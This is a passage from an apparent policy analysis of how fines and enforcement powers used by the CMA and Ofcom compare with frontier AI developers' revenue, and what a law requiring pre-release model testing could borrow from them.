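Revenue also overstates a developer's ability to pay. According to Kahawatungu's article, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters the article covers. A fine of $459 million would have taken nearly half of that profit.

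#### What would the existing penalties mean to a developer?

The next table compares some of the penalties in the record with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, showing how long the company took to bring in the same amount. It assumes an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| All six CMA fines for breaking consumer law | £11.85 million | 2 hours |
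| All Ofcom's fines under the OSA | About £8 million | 80 minutes |
| Wayfair's fine, the CMA's largest | £4.8 million | 49 minutes |
| Euro Car Parks' fine for not answering | £473,000 | 5 minutes |
| Meta's fine for inaccurate answers | £450,000 | 5 minutes |
| Daily penalty the CMA proposed for Euro Car Parks | £11,000 a day | 7 seconds |
| Ofcom's usual lower daily penalty for not answering | £200 a day | About a tenth of a second |

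The comparison is unfair to the regulators, because most of these companies are much smaller than Anthropic and a regulator would fine a larger company more. The £11,000 a day was more than 6% of the average daily turnover of Euro Car Parks' parent. A similar share of Anthropic's revenue would be nearly $12 million a day, which its managers would certainly notice. But Meta's fine suggests that regulators do not always impose larger penalties on very large companies.

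### Can a fine after the release do any good?

Fines after the event suit breaches that a company can put right. The AA could correct its prices and refund each £3 fee, which left its customers roughly as if they had paid the price they first saw. A developer that misses a test before release cannot put that right in the same way, because it can only submit the model for testing after people have been able to use it.

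Ofcom opened its case on Instagram's Instants feature about five months after people began using it. Its director of enforcement, George Lusty, said at the time, "You wouldn't launch a new car without testing it properly", according to Fox. If Ofcom finds that Meta's risk assessment was inadequate, it can order a better one, but people will already have used the feature without that protection.

A late test might still reveal a weakness that the developer can fix, or lead the developer to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. A missed test is therefore less serious for a model like Claude than for one that anyone can download.

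#### Would the developer comply because it has more models to release?

A developer that releases a model every few months has to deal with the regulator repeatedly. The fine for the first refusal might come too late to affect that model's release but in time to affect the fourth or fifth. If the law treated every refusal as a separate breach, the developer would also incur further penalties while the first case continued.

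Ofcom's dealings with the large platforms offer some support for this. In March 2026 it demanded that they assess the risks of significant updates before children could use them, and tell Ofcom when they had done so. Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* gives the launch of new AI tools as an example of such an update. By 21 May, Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat and YouTube had agreed to notify Ofcom whenever they updated their risk assessments before making significant changes (Ofcom, 2026). TikTok said it would do so where required. Ofcom says the commitment goes beyond what the OSA requires, and it secured the commitment without fining any of these platforms under the Act.

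The same announcement shows the limits of public pressure. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to any significant changes to the feeds that recommend videos to children, and maintained that the feeds were already safe. A platform could lose viewers and advertising by changing its feed, but risks little by telling Ofcom about a new feature. Meta also launched Instants in the same month as the commitments. Frontier developers might similarly agree to announce a model but not to delay it.

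Publicity might affect some developers more than a fine would. Anthropic expects to have public shareholders soon, and an official finding that it had released a dangerous model without testing it could worry investors and business customers. Directors might also respond to personal liability, though no prosecution has yet tested this.

### What could a testing law copy?

#### A power to act before the case ends

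The hypothetical regulator could not intervene in the two weeks between the refusal and the release. Ofcom also lacked a quick remedy in the suicide forum case, and Griffiths (2026) has suggested a power to make a provider take interim action in urgent cases. The equivalent under a testing law would be an order to briefly delay a model's release while the regulator tested it.

Delaying a model that turned out to be safe would be expensive. A month's delay that reduced Anthropic's revenue by 3% would cost it about $170 million. The order should therefore expire automatically after a few weeks, require evidence of a serious risk and be open to a fast appeal. The suicide forum case is good evidence that a regulator may need such a power, but not that the power would work, because Ofcom has never applied even for the court orders it can already seek.

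#### Penalties that survive late compliance

Ofcom fined the provider of Xgroovy £700,000 even though it had added age checks, because it had added them late. But the suicide forum's provider avoided a court order by improving its geoblock. A testing law could follow the Xgroovy example, so that a developer would still face a penalty if it handed over its model only after the launch.

The drawback is that a developer who will be fined anyway has less reason to cooperate. Reducing the fine for handing over the model quickly would give it an incentive. The law should also let the regulator continue with a case about the original refusal without issuing a new provisional decision, as Ofcom did for Im.ge. The developer would still need a chance to comment on any new evidence.

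#### Silence that costs more than an answer

If fines were like the £30,000 that Ofcom imposed on the provider of Xgroovy, a developer would pay little for withholding a damaging test result. The CMA's policy is that a consumer-law fine should exceed the company's likely gain by a material amount, and a testing law could set fines for withholding information the same way.

Before a large daily penalty begins, the regulator should have to confirm that a named person at the developer has received its demand. Euro Car Parks said it had mistaken the CMA's emails for a scam. The CMA rejected that excuse, but another company might have a better reason for not responding.

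#### A discount that depends on the next model

The CMA can withdraw the AA's 40% discount if the AA stops complying with the settlement. A testing regulator could make a developer's discount depend on submitting its next model on time. Since the next model might be only 12 weeks away, this would give the developer an immediate reason to cooperate.

Settlements leave the law untested in court, which is a bigger problem for a new duty than for long-established consumer rules. The regulator should at least publish its reasons, as the CMA did with the AA. Settling also doesn't guarantee a quick outcome, as shown by the Meta case, in which the company received a 25% discount.

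#### Duties that are easy to check

The AA's pricing was much easier to check than X's risk assessment and moderation. The European Commission's Grok investigation was also undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle, so slow progress is not unique to Ofcom. A testing law could require a developer to announce a model a fixed number of days before release and provide access by a fixed date, so that anyone who had the two dates could check whether it had complied.

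A developer could meet both deadlines and still provide too little access for useful tests. The law would also need to require adequate access and let the regulator investigate whether the developer had provided it. In May, Ofcom was considering two investigative powers for the large platforms: an audit by an independent expert, and remote inspections that would let officials watch algorithms and moderation systems working in real time. Both give a regulator more than the company's own account, but they cost money and expose trade secrets, so the law would have to limit who could see the results.

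#### Public records of who complied

The public has to rely on Ofcom's summaries of the performance data that X sends to the regulator. The OSA will require some large services to publish annual transparency reports, but Ofcom's *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety* shows that it was still consulting on its approach in November 2026. It will send the final notices next year, more than three years after the Act became law.

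A testing law could start with a simpler measure, a public list showing when each developer submitted its model, when the tests finished and when the model went on sale. Customers and investors could then see which developers had released models before the tests finished, without waiting for a fine. The regulator would have to withhold some details, because a full test report might teach criminals how to misuse a model. It could publish each entry only after the model's release, because a submission date could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors.
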